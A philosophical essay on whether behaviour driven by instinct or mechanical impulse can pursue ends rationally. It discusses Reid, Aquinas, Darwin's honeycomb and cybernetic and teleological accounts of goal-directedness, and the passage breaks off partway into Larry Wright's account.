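# Can agents driven by mechanical impulses pursue rational ends?

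## The question and its terms

Philosophers of action study the difference between what a creature does and what merely happens to it. One of their older problems concerns behaviour that looks purposeful but seems to involve no thought, such as a newborn feeding, a bee building a comb or, more recently, a computer program choosing its next move. Can a system driven by mechanical impulses pursue an end, and can that pursuit count as rational?

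The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) gave a useful example in *The Principles of Action*, an essay from 1788 (modernised text, Reid 2011). He pointed out that each time a newborn sucks to feed, about thirty pairs of muscles, each with its own nerve, must contract in the right order. The infant does this without teaching or practice. Yet it will suck a finger or a twig as readily as the nipple, and Reid concluded that it does not know what sucking is for.

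Reid thought that a sucking infant is not pursuing milk. Hunger makes it start sucking, and it stops when the hunger stops, but it does not know that sucking relieves hunger. Reid argues for this in the companion essay (Reid 2004, in *The Will*). To will something, a person must have some conception of it. A newborn has no conception of sucking before it first sucks, so it does not will to suck.

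The twig is weaker evidence than it looks, because somebody groping for a light switch in a dark room will press any bump on the wall while still trying to turn on the light. We would learn more from what the infant does when no milk comes, and here the physiology mostly supports Reid, because newborns go on sucking things that never give any. *Longitudinal changes in infant non-nutritive sucking across the first year of life* attributes this milkless sucking to a central pattern generator, a network of nerve cells that produces a rhythm of about two sucks a second in bursts of six to twelve. The behaviour first appears about fifteen weeks into gestation, long before any milk is available.

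Still, milk does affect the rhythm of sucking. According to *Infant factors that impact the ecology of human milk secretion and composition*, the rhythm drops to about one suck a second during feeding, and infants keep adjusting it as the flow changes. Much of that slowing occurs simply because infants need to swallow, which closes the airway. An experiment by the psychologists DeCasper and Fifer, described in *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen*, is a harder case for Reid. They gave newborns a pacifier and played a recording of the mother's voice depending on how the infant sucked. The infants, who had spent at most twelve hours with their mothers since birth, changed their sucking to turn the voice on. The effects of sucking can therefore shape how a newborn sucks, but this doesn't show that anything in the newborn represents milk.

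### The words

An *impulse* here is a push towards a kind of behaviour that arises without deliberation, such as the urge to grab a glass sliding off a table. A *drive* is a standing internal state that produces impulses and subsides when the creature meets a need. Hunger, for example, may send someone to the fridge three times in an evening, and it subsides after dinner.

An *end* is what a creature does something for, whether or not the creature knows it. People blinked to keep their eyes moist long before anyone knew that blinking did this. A *goal* is a narrower kind of end, one that the system itself pursues, as opposed to one that its maker or an observer has in mind. A shopper who comes in for bread has bread as a goal. Whoever laid out the shop may have the goal of making the shopper walk past the sweets on the way, but the shopper does not have that goal.

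An *intention* is a commitment to an end or a course of action that organises the choice of means. For example, someone who has decided to catch Friday's early train packs on Thursday and turns down a late dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports that most philosophers of action have given up trying to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs, because intentions play a role in planning that desires and beliefs do not play by themselves.

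*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. Beliefs and desires have it as much as intentions do. The belief that the bakery is shut is about the bakery, even if the believer doesn't intend to go there. The *higher faculties* are the capacities that philosophers traditionally ranked above impulse: reasoning, deliberation, will and reflection on one's own motives. A person uses them when she stops halfway through an angry email to ask whether she is defending a colleague or just enjoying herself.

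The definition of impulse is deliberately minimal and leaves open whether an impulse includes any idea of its result. Reid's own definition rules this out. *Instinct and Explanation in Thomas Reid’s Theory of Action* (Lindsay, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which instinct is a natural blind impulse "without having any end in view". Anyone who accepts that definition has no need to observe infants, because it already settles the question.

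The article *Instinct* in the 1797 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica puts the same clause into its definition, concludes that infants and bees act without motives, and then accuses the naturalist William Smellie of begging the question by speaking of instinctive motives. But the article also reports that within ten minutes of birth, before anything touches its mouth, a vigorous infant stretches its neck and turns its head from side to side, and it refers to "the object of its pursuit". The definition settles without discussion whether a creature with an object of pursuit has an end in view. Defining an impulse as an urge *for* something would also settle the question by definition, because every twitch would then have a goal.

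### Three questions in one

The title question runs together three that need separate answers.

One question is whether the system has an end at all. A stone rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, but nobody thinks it rolls in order to get there.

Part of the question is whether the end is the agent's own. Reid compared the bee to a child turning the handle of a barrel organ. The child produces good music, but the art belongs to whoever built the organ, and Reid likewise attributed the geometry of the honeycomb to the bee's Maker. Biologists have since replaced God with natural selection in this explanation, but the question remains. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher of biology James DiFrisco takes the goal of a behaviour to be the aspect of fitness that it serves. DiFrisco thinks the further claim that organisms devise their own goals can be tested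 only with subjects who can report on their own minds. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell disagrees, arguing that all living things can be genuine causes of what they do, not just vehicles for their genes.

The essay's test case is a hare that was foraging until a fox appeared and is now trying to escape. It did not have that goal a minute ago, and its genes did not specify that it would dart left. This is a good reply to the view that genes determine each movement, but a weaker one to DiFrisco, who allows that an evolved mechanism can take in context and weigh conflicting signals. The hare's goal is plainly recent and responsive to circumstances, but the two sides have not agreed on what ownership requires, so it remains open whether the goal is the hare's own in a sense that the bee's is not.

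Whether an agent pursues an end rationally is a separate question from whether the end is the agent's own. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss has an end of their own but pursues it irrationally.

### What makes an end rational

Whether a bee acts rationally might depend on what "rational" means. Its honeycomb is about as well suited to its purpose as anything a human engineer has made, but many philosophers would not recognise that as a sense of "rational". Kacelnik (2004), in *The tribulations of Rationality in Philosophy, Economics and Biology*, gave each of the three disciplines its own notion. Philosophers ask whether someone adopts beliefs for appropriate reasons. *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?* defines the other two notions without mentioning what goes on in anyone's mind. Biologically rational behaviour is adaptive or helps survival, as an eye-blink does, while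 economically rational behaviour maximises utility, a measure of how far outcomes satisfy an agent's preferences.

Applied to ends, the word can mean at least three things.

Calling an end rational can mean that the end happens to serve the creature well. Nourishment serves a newborn well, even if the newborn has no opinion about it.

It can mean that the creature pursues the end by suitable means. A burglar who studies the alarm, learns when the neighbours are out and brings the right tools is rational in this way, even if burglary is ruining his life. Means can be suitable to different degrees. The newborn's sucking serves its end at the breast but not on a twig, whereas the burglar tries a window if he finds the back door bolted.

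Or it can mean that the agent adopted the end because it saw the end as worth pursuing. For example, someone takes up running after deciding that health matters more than evenings on the sofa. Philosophers disagree about whether reason can choose ends this way. According to Reid in *The Will*, everyone grants that judgement finds the means to an end, but some deny that it also weighs the ends. For them, preferring pleasure to virtue is like preferring cheese to lobster. Reid answered that even with cheese and lobster, we can judge that the two tastes are equally good, and that both diners would agree.

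The reply is clever, but it does not fully establish Reid's conclusion. Two diners can easily agree that their tastes are equally good, but the opponents deny that a similar verdict is possible when ends really compete. If they are right, nobody's ends, including those of adult humans, are rational in this last sense, and much of the difference between the infant and the adult is skill in finding means.

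No one in the debate denies that impulses regularly lead creatures to ends that serve them well. The arguments are about the other two senses.

### What "mechanical" can and cannot mean

Reid called instinct and habit mechanical because both operate without will, intention or thought. He distinguished them from rational motives and from the appetites people share with animals. A modern reader is more likely to take "mechanical" to mean "physically caused". On that reading, the question no longer separates mechanical impulses from deliberation, because deliberation goes on in a brain and events in brains have physical causes.

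Reid could have resisted this, since he held that a free agent is the uncaused cause of its own choices. Most philosophers of action disagree with him. On the most widely accepted account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an action is intentional because the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way.

Donald Davidson, one of the founders of that account, illustrated why the proviso matters with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber intends to rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip, and the intention so unnerves him that his hand slackens and the man falls. Another climber might have the same intention and let go on purpose. The intention is among the causes of both movements. But if the rope snagged, the deliberate climber would shake it free, while the unnerved climber's hand would slacken just as before, regardless of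 the rope.

That suggests a more useful contrast, between behaviour fixed by a trigger and behaviour that depends on what it will achieve. Reid once saw a man bet that he could keep his eyes open while a friend aimed a mock punch at them. This is very hard to do, even for someone who knows that no blow will land, because the approaching fist triggers the blink largely regardless of whether blinking will achieve anything. A boxer who slips real punches and ignores feints, by contrast, moves when moving will help him avoid a blow.

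A result that has not happened yet cannot cause anything, so behaviour that "depends on what it will achieve" must depend on something already present in the creature. This might be a signal of how things are going, as when milk flow alters the rhythm of sucking, or a trace of what earlier attempts produced. It might also be a *goal representation*, an internal state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Newborns are hard to classify because a creature can have signals of how things are going without having a goal representation.

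The answer also depends on how strictly we define goal-directed action. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, note that very young infants already perform goal-directed actions if the term just means movements organised around an object. A stricter definition requires the child to choose an action because of the current value of its result. Experimenters test for this by changing that value, as in the devaluation test, and children succeed only from about the age of two.

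### What hangs on the answer

The question matters partly because it bears on blame. A newborn that punches its parent on the nose is not responsible, as Lindsay explains on Reid's behalf, because it had no conception of what would happen when it moved. Reid applied the same idea to adults. In his view, we attribute an action done from passion partly to the person and partly to the passion, and not to the person at all if we think the passion was irresistible. For anyone who shares this view, deciding where a person's own ends begin also means deciding where blame begins.

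The question also concerns the minds of animals. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the case for treating every organism as an agent is theoretically unsound and lacks support in current biology. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticise, replies in Quanta Magazine that agency in her sense is only an organism regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets, and involves no conscious desire or intentionality. The dispute is partly about the word "agency" and partly about which cases to start from. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have usually taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency. An animal then tends to be described in terms of the human capacities it lacks.

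Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on which account of agency we start from. If it is right to attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no obvious obstacle to attributing them to artificial systems. If a system must also have the right internal states, representing the right things, it is far from obvious that artificial systems qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that the most basic kind of agency requires no mental states, but does require a metabolism by which the agent keeps itself going. By that standard, a bacterium has the goal of continuing to exist, while a computer has no goals, however well it plans.

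## Being moved to an end and moving oneself to it

The question of whose end a creature pursues is much older than the dispute over bacteria and computers. Aristotle approached it in *On the Soul* (III.9–11) by asking what makes an animal move from place to place. His answer was desire. The animal perceives or imagines something, wants it, and moves towards it. Perception alone can't explain the movement, because some animals perceive things but spend their whole lives in one spot. Knowledge alone can't explain it either, since a person can know medicine without healing anyone.

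Deliberation is a further power, and Aristotle attributed it only to animals that can calculate. A thirsty dog goes to the water it smells, but a hiker who knows of two springs, one nearer and one cleaner, has to compare them by a single standard before she sets off.

The dog and the hiker both move for the sake of water. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who took much of his psychology from Aristotle, tried to say exactly how they pursue it differently.

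### The archer and the arrow

Aquinas argues in *Whether it is proper to the rational nature to act for an end*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, that every agent acts for an end, whether or not it has a mind. An agent with no tendency towards a particular effect would not do one thing rather than another. Since agents do produce particular effects, each must have such a tendency, and whatever it tends towards is its end. This notion of an end is so broad that even a stone rolling downhill has one, so it is a weak claim to say that a dog does.

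Aquinas distinguishes things by how they reach their ends. A man moves himself to his end, whereas an arrow reaches its target only because an archer aimed it. Aquinas thinks everything that lacks reason, including animals, is like the arrow, and that God directs it to its end.

A dog seems unlike an arrow because it can see its target, and Aquinas agreed that it does. In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, he says that a voluntary act needs a source inside the agent and some knowledge of the end, and that animals have both. They grasp what they are after through their senses and an "estimative power", the capacity by which a sheep takes a wolf to be dangerous. But they don't know the thing "under the aspect of end" or understand how their own act relates to it, so they pursue it without deliberating. Aquinas calls such behaviour imperfectly voluntary, and reserves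 praise and blame for perfectly voluntary acts.

So the comparison with the arrow is a loose one, because an arrow is pushed from outside, while God gave the dog an inclination within itself. Daniel De Haan (2019), in *Approaching Other Animals with Caution*, builds on this side of Aquinas and reads him as treating animals as psychological agents with their own powers of perceiving, wanting and moving.

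### The argument in premises

Aquinas distinguishes two senses of "intend" in *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals*. In a loose sense an arrow "intends" the target, because it tends there. In the proper sense only the archer does. His case for denying animals the proper sense comes from several articles, and it needs these premises:

1. To intend an end properly is to order something to it, whether one's own movement or something else's.
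2. To order something to an end, an agent must know the end as an end and know how the means relates to it.
3. Only reason provides that knowledge.
4. Other animals lack reason.
5. If a thing heads for an end without ordering itself there, something with reason must have directed it.

The first four premises imply that animals don't properly intend anything. The fifth, which introduces the archer, is a separate claim, since the other four could be true even if nobody aimed anything.

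The first premise is close to a definition, so there is little in it to object to. But people who accept it can still think that animals have goals, since pursuing something may not require arranging one's means around it.

The second premise conflates two kinds of knowledge. An agent can know that a certain movement will get it a certain thing, and it can know that the thing is an end, one good among others, which it might weigh against the rest and give up. A three-year-old who drags a stool across the kitchen to reach the biscuits has the first kind of knowledge and perhaps very little of the second. This example may not have troubled Aquinas, who quotes with approval Nemesius's line (which he credits to Gregory of Nyssa) that "children and irrational animals act willingly but not from choice". Still, the child is plainly ordering a means to an end. If she can do that without thinking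 of the biscuits *as* an end, the premise requires too much.

Aquinas denies animals the first kind of knowledge as well. He holds that they move because natural instinct makes them desire the end, not because they think the movement will gain it. He gives no evidence for this, and De Haan, who sides with him, gives an example that casts doubt on it. A dog that wants to see a squirrel in a tree walks round the tree, but to get at a mole it digs. The dog might just have one routine for things in trees and another for things underground. To find out, someone would have to change what the movement achieves, or what its result is worth to the dog, and see whether the dog changes its behaviour. The devaluation test changes what the result is worth.

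Aquinas defends the third premise by saying that only reason grasps universals. The human will aims at the good in general, so no particular good settles what a person will do, and she can compare one good with another. An animal's appetite is for particular things. This is a decent argument about the second kind of knowledge, because it's hard to see how a creature could ask whether stags are worth chasing without some general idea of worth. It is much weaker about the first kind, because knowing that digging gets you this mole doesn't seem to require a universal.

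The fourth premise is that no known nonhuman species meets Aquinas's conditions for rational agency. De Haan simply presumes this, and doesn't expect researchers on animal behaviour to object. De Haan also presumes that language requires rational agency, and most of those researchers think that only humans have language. But these two claims don't support the premise, because a creature might have rational agency without having language.

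### The hound at the crossroads

In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, Aquinas fairly states the best counterexample to his own view. The example goes back to the Stoic Chrysippus. A hound chasing a stag comes to a place where the stag could have taken any of three roads. It sniffs at the first two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The hound seems to have reasoned that the stag took one of the three roads and didn't take the first or second, so it must have taken the third.

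The reply is that orderly movement is evidence of reason in its cause, which need not be the thing that moves. Clocks keep time because a clockmaker reasoned, and an arrow flies as straight as if it could steer itself. On this view, the cleverness in the hound's behavior belongs to God.

This shows that the hound need not be reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that it isn't. The same reply could be made about any feat, including those that everyone would readily call reasoning in a person. A clock also does nothing comparable to the hound, whose behavior at the third road depends on what it found at the other two.

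Aquinas would have done better to offer a simpler account of what goes on in the hound. Suppose the hound has some expectation of finding the stag down each road, and each failed sniff weakens one of those expectations. After two failures only the third is still strong, and the hound follows it without needing to grasp "or" or "not". Or suppose the hound is just eager to run and gives up sniffing after two disappointments. These accounts don't all predict the same behaviour. A hound that has ruled out two roads ought to be surer of the third than it was at first, and might run faster, whereas a merely disappointed hound might slow down.

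If the hound does reason by exclusion, that would be a problem for Aquinas, who follows Aristotle in treating choice as the selection of something for the sake of an end. But the hound would still be reasoning only about where the stag went, and nothing in the story suggests that it ever wonders whether to chase stags.

Aquinas offers one piece of evidence that animals don't choose: "all that share in one nature, invariably act in the same way". His argument depends heavily on this empirical claim, because the clock comparison alone can't show that animals don't choose. Reid later made a similar claim, that no animal ever invented its craft or improved on it, and that bees build no better or worse than when Virgil wrote about them.

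The claim is more plausible for honeycombs than for animals in general. Reid himself noted that people can teach the more intelligent animals things they don't do by instinct. One dog learns to herd sheep while its brother learns to find truffles. Aquinas could answer that the trainer, too, directs the animal as an archer directs an arrow. But that answer doesn't cover what animals learn on their own. De Haan thinks any adequate version of Aquinas's psychology must include such learning, since animals develop their abilities through encounters with other animals and with their surroundings. Two hounds with different pasts may well act differently at the crossroads, even if nobody trained either of them.

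There is also a risk of circularity. William McDougall (1908), in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, reported that most psychologists of the day used "instinct" only for innate tendencies common to all members of a species. On that usage, instincts are uniform by definition, so their uniformity does not show how much of an animal's behaviour is instinctive.

Even perfectly uniform behavior would be weak evidence that agents are driven by mechanical impulses rather than reasons. When a cinema catches fire, everyone heads for the exits, and each of them has an excellent reason. Variation is no better as evidence of choice, since a roulette wheel produces varied results without choosing them.

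The sheep is a harder case for Aquinas than he allows. He says that a sheep eating one grass and refusing another no more makes a choice than fire does in rising, because nature has fixed the sheep's appetite on the one grass. But a sheep will leave its favourite grass when a wolf appears, so its appetite is fixed only relative to how hungry it is, what it can see and what it fears. It is less clear that having an appetite fixed in this sense distinguishes the sheep from the shepherd, who would also stop eating if a wolf appeared.

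### If nobody is aiming

The fifth premise, that only something with reason can direct what does not direct itself, looked very secure before Darwin. Reid's example of the bee shows why. If all the cells in a comb are to have the same size and regular shape, with no gaps between them, they must be triangles, squares or hexagons. Bees use hexagons, which are the best of these for strength and convenience. If a human had designed the comb, Reid says, everyone would conclude that the designer understood its principles. The bee understands none of them, so Reid compares it to the child at the barrel organ and credits the geometry to the bee's maker. Reid also points out, in *The Will*, that animals do countless things that have an obvious purpose, with no prior conception of what they are going to do.

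The argument has the same form as the one about the clock, and it is good as long as only a designer can produce such a fit between work and purpose. Charles Darwin, in the 1861 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, was just as impressed by the comb. He repeated the mathematicians' view that bees "have practically solved a recondite problem", that of holding the most honey with the least wax, but he explained the solution without a geometer. Bumblebees make rough, rounded cells. A Mexican bee, *Melipona*, makes nearly spherical ones and builds a flat wall wherever two spheres would otherwise intersect. Darwin argued that a hive bee needs only a slightly improved version of that habit, with the spheres evenly spaced, to make hexagonal cells. A hive uses twelve to fifteen pounds of sugar to make a pound of wax, so the swarms that wasted the least wax did best and passed on their instincts.

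On Darwin's account, as on Reid's, bees do not understand the angles of the comb they build. But if Darwin was right, the fifth premise is false, because the comb's shape suits its purpose even though no reasoner gave it that shape.

Aquinas's first four premises are as strong or weak as they were before, and his distinction between heading for an end and ordering oneself to it doesn't depend on God. The arrow analogy is the problem, because the arrow gets its end from an archer who has the target in mind, whereas natural selection has nothing in mind. Some philosophers think a history of selection can still give a behaviour an end. Those who disagree must find the end in the animal or say that the behaviour only appears to have one.

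Aquinas had already described an end in the animal, at least in the case of the hound. If we remove God from his account, the hound still sees the stag and wants it, and there is no longer anyone else the end could belong to. That is some reason to call the end the hound's own, but it isn't conclusive, because the end may belong to nobody.

The bee's comb is different, because the bee surely does not want to use as little wax as possible. According to the eighth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica (1860), some instincts bring the animal "a gratification which it knows" while also serving an end that it neither knows nor intends. The article borrows a comparison from Lord Brougham, who imagined a man rubbing his hands to warm them and moulding a watch in the process. The man's wish for warmth explains why he rubs his hands, but it doesn't explain the watch. Similarly, a bee might enjoy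 working wax, and might even have that as a goal, but we would still need another explanation of the hexagons, such as the one Darwin offered.

Anyone who replaces God with natural selection in Aquinas's argument also has to give up the strict version of his evidence, that all bees act in exactly the same way. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's article on instinct, the theory of natural selection assumes that instincts, like bodily structures, tend to vary from the type, and that the advantageous variations accumulate. If all bees had acted in exactly the same way, there would have been no variations to select.

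The archer comparison has another problem, unrelated to biology. Aquinas thought that nature also directs the human will toward the good in general, an aim no one chooses. If an end given by something else could never be one's own, then on his view people would have no ends of their own either, which he plainly didn't believe. He thought people differ from animals because they control what they do about the aim they were born with. So getting its inclinations from something else can't by itself make the hound's ends less than fully its own.

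### Reid's three kinds of motive

Aquinas draws one main line, between creatures with reason and everything else, while Reid draws two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid's Ethics*, nearly half of Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) is a detailed classification of motives, which he called "principles of action".

His mechanical principles are instinct and habit. By instinct he means a blind impulse that we follow, very often "without any conception of what we do" (quoted in Lindsay). Habit works the same way, except that we acquire it.

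The animal principles are the ones we share with other animals. They include appetites such as hunger, desires such as the desire for power or esteem, and affections both kind and hostile. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, to have such a motive a creature must at least conceive of the object or action that attracts it, but it need not judge that object to be good or have any further belief about it. Reid wrote, "Whether brutes have anything that can properly be called belief, I cannot say". The conception may also be quite limited. In Reid's example, a dog is fond of whoever feeds it, even when that person is about to kill it, because it notices what people do but not what they intend.

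The rational principles are a concern for one's good on the whole and a sense of duty. These "can have no existence in beings not endowed with reason", because they require someone to compare courses of action and judge between them. Hume's followers and Kant's later disagreed about whether reason can supply motives of its own.

The extra line affects how Reid and Aquinas treat a hungry animal. Aquinas applies the comparison with the archer to everything an animal does. A dog going to its bowl apprehends the food and wants it, but something else is still leading it there. Reid uses the organ and its builder as a comparison for instincts like comb-building. For him, the dog, by contrast, acts from appetite, so it has the food in view, and an account of its behaviour that mentioned only its maker's purposes would be incomplete.

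On instinct, Aquinas credits animals with more than Reid does. He says that animals desire the end by natural instinct, which implies that they want something even when they have no idea how their movements will get it. Reid defines instincts as blind. Aquinas's account could easily accommodate a bee that wanted honeycomb, even dimly, but Reid could not call that bee's building pure instinct.

They also disagree about whether animals have a will. Aquinas holds that there can be no will without reason, though he attributes voluntary movement to animals by a kind of resemblance. Reid allows that animals and small children may act from will, but denies that they have power over it. In the first of the *Essays*, he says that animals necessarily follow the strongest impulse of the moment, which is why people can train them but can't govern them by law.

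Reid's account has the further advantage of explaining how a blind impulse can come to have an end. A newborn's hunger is an uneasy feeling with no object. Once we find out that food removes the feeling, we also desire food, and the feeling and the desire then "remain through life inseparable", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. We call the two together hunger. Reid's late paper *Of Power* gives the same account of movement in general. Lindsay quotes him as thinking that our first exertions are instinctive, that we then notice what follows from them, and that we learn to make them on purpose when we want the result. For example, an infant whose flailing hand hits a rattle eventually learns to hit it deliberately.

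Scholars disagree about whether the infant is active when it first flails. Gideon Yaffe sees no reason to think that it is. Lindsay replies that Reid's infant already has a rudimentary active power and a natural inclination to use it, even though it has no idea what will happen. On Lindsay's reading, the infant is active from the start but does not have full agency until it can conceive of what it wills.

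Adults still rely on the mechanical principles. A man who decides to swallow his food knows nothing about the muscles involved, and Reid says he would starve before he learned to direct them himself. He wills to swallow, and instinct moves the muscles. So an agent can understand the end of an action and have good reason to pursue it, even though blind impulses carry out nearly all of the action.

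Reid thought that understanding one's ends was not enough for full agency. He imagined a puppet with understanding and a will but no power over what it wills. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that it would be an intelligent machine, as subject to the laws of motion as any lump of matter. This conclusion concerns freedom and follows from his view that a free agent must be able to will otherwise. The puppet could still have ends and pursue them sensibly, since it would know what it was after and could work out another route if one failed.

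## Goal-seeking as a pattern of behaviour

Reid's puppet would know what end it was pursuing, but the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose without referring to what an agent knows. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study an object only through its inputs and outputs, ignoring how it works inside. If their definition succeeds, a creature that runs entirely on impulse can have a purpose, and so can a machine.

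"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A clock doesn't qualify because, although people use it for a purpose, its hands don't move towards any final position. A gun doesn't qualify either, because it can just as well be fired at random. A torpedo that steers towards its target does qualify, because reaching a target is part of how it works.

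The torpedo works by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between a thing and its goal controls what it does next, so as to shrink the gap. If the ship turns left, its signal shifts left, and the torpedo turns left too. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point, though not necessarily during the movement. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to correct the strike, so it has to aim beforehand.

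Feedback can also fail by overcorrecting. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. A machine that overshoots with every correction behaves in much the same way. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests, from this likeness, that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

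### A heater and a glass of water

Suppose a heater checks the temperature of a room, T, at regular intervals and each time closes half the gap to 20 degrees:

T(next) = T + 0.5(20 − T)

A room that starts at 16 degrees warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5. If someone then opens a window and the room loses one degree per step, the temperature settles at 18. At that point the room is two degrees below the target of 20, and the heater adds half of that gap, which replaces the degree lost through the window.

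If a window is open, a heater set to 20 degrees might warm a room only to 18. Someone who saw only the steady temperature might guess that the heater was set to 18, and would have to shut the window to find out otherwise. So a system can have a goal that it never reaches, and we may have to interfere with the system to discover what the goal is.

A glass of water at 16 degrees sits in a room that stays at 20. Heat flows into the water in proportion to the gap, so with a suitable interval between readings the water also goes to 18, 19 and 19.5. It obeys the same equation, but nobody thinks it is trying to reach 20 degrees. The window doesn't help to tell the two apart, because if a cold pack against the glass removes one degree a step, the water will also settle at 18.

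Rosenblueth and colleagues could distinguish the heater from the water, because they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it. The heater does, whereas the water takes all its heat from the room. But a mug of tea that cools from 24 degrees to 22, 21 and 20.5 passes this test too, because it supplies the heat it gives off. The test also excludes too much. They classed a bird's soaring as passive because the energy comes from the air, so a buzzard would have no purpose while gliding towards a rabbit.

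Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that feedback explains how a system steers towards a target once the target is active, but not how one target comes to matter rather than another. The heater's target, for example, depends on where somebody set the dial.

### Parts that can come apart

Later writers tried to describe the pattern more exactly. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces the best-known description to the philosopher Ernest Nagel and to Gerd Sommerhoff, who wanted one account to cover people, simpler organisms and machines. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be *plastic*, meaning it can reach the result by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise divert it.

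The standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water. If it sweats, its muscles release water into the blood.

The glass of water is also plastic and persistent. It reaches 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or 35, and if you warm it in your hands, it returns to 20 afterwards. A marble in a bowl likewise returns to the bottom from wherever you push it. To exclude such cases, Nagel added a third condition, that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

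His illustration was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If you disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because only a linkage connects the two, not a law of nature. Similarly, if you cut the wire from the heater's sensor, the heater can be off or on full when the room is at 16 degrees. The water has no wire to cut, since physics makes the flow of heat depend on the temperature gap.

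Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that this fails. If you smash the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so the marble depends on a structure as much as the engine does. One could say the same of the glass, because water in a vacuum flask would hardly respond to the room's temperature. Bedau also tries several other readings of Nagel's condition. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature has two independent variables, and a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet has two independent forces pulling it back, but neither is any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. If we also require the forces to coordinate with each other, we exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

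Nagel's idea works better if it is limited to systems like the heater, in which one part registers the temperature and another changes it, and the first can be inaccurate. A candle held under the sensor keeps the heater off while the room freezes. This error can't occur in the water, because its actual temperature determines the flow. Bedau's most elaborate pendulum, in which the length of the band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, also lacks a part that registers the bob's position, since the traffic carries no information about it.

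So the narrower condition separates the heater from the water and the pendulums. But to apply it, we have to look inside the system, or at least tamper with its parts, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

Bedau argues instead that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits no one. If an animal's organ of balance were a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its return to the bottom would benefit the animal and contribute to its goal of staying upright. This convincingly explains how the marble could acquire a function. It is less convincing about goals, because a heater left running in an abandoned house still keeps the room at 20 degrees, although nobody benefits. Okasha notes that a thing can have a function without having a goal, or the reverse. A stag's antlers, for example, have a function, but it makes no sense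 to ask what their goal is.

### Searching for what is not there

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly every step of the original definition. He observes that its notion of behaviour is so broad that a perfectly still object is "behaving" if other things move around it. The definition also describes a goal as a "correlation" with another object without saying what a correlation is. If any mutual relation will do, a torpedo that misses the ship and sinks into the mud has reached a definite relation to the mud. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object".

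The objection that has lasted best is that people can pursue goals that don't exist. A woman who searches her house for keys she left on a train is clearly behaving purposefully. But the house contains no keys that she could end up in any relation to, or that could send her signals to correct her course.

A defender of the definition could say that the goal is whatever *would* end the search. The woman would stop if she found her keys, just as the heater would get the room to 20 if someone shut the window. This is a good reply, but it doesn't always identify a single goal. A torpedo with no ship in range might circle until it picked up the sound of a propeller. A recording of a propeller would also end its search, so it isn't clear whether the torpedo is looking for ships or for noise. The woman might pick up a similar set of keys, but she would go back to searching once they failed to fit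 the lock. The obvious explanation is that something in her stands for her own keys, and that explanation again relies on her mind.

The reply is even weaker for an alchemist who spends his life looking for the philosopher's stone. The stone does not exist, so his search could not have succeeded, and we have to say what he believed in order to say what he was looking for.

The same uncertainty affects simple animals. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright concluded from experiments with artificial light that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. He thought the function of this movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something else that varies with the light, such as safety from predators. On either view, the plankton use light to guide their movement,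 but they benefit from something other than the light itself.

### Adding a history

Wright proposed to identify what behaviour is for by asking why it occurs. On his formula, behaviour is for the sake of a result if two things are true:

1. The behaviour tends to bring the result about.
2. The behaviour occurs *because* it tends to bring the result about.

Behaviour is goal-seeking if it meets two conditions. The first is that it tends to bring about a certain result, and the second is that it happens because it tends to bring about that result. A dog scratches at the back door in order to get it opened, because scratching has got it opened before. A glass of cold water warming to 20 degrees in a room meets the first condition, since warming does bring it to that temperature. But it fails the second, because the water warms only because the room is hotter.

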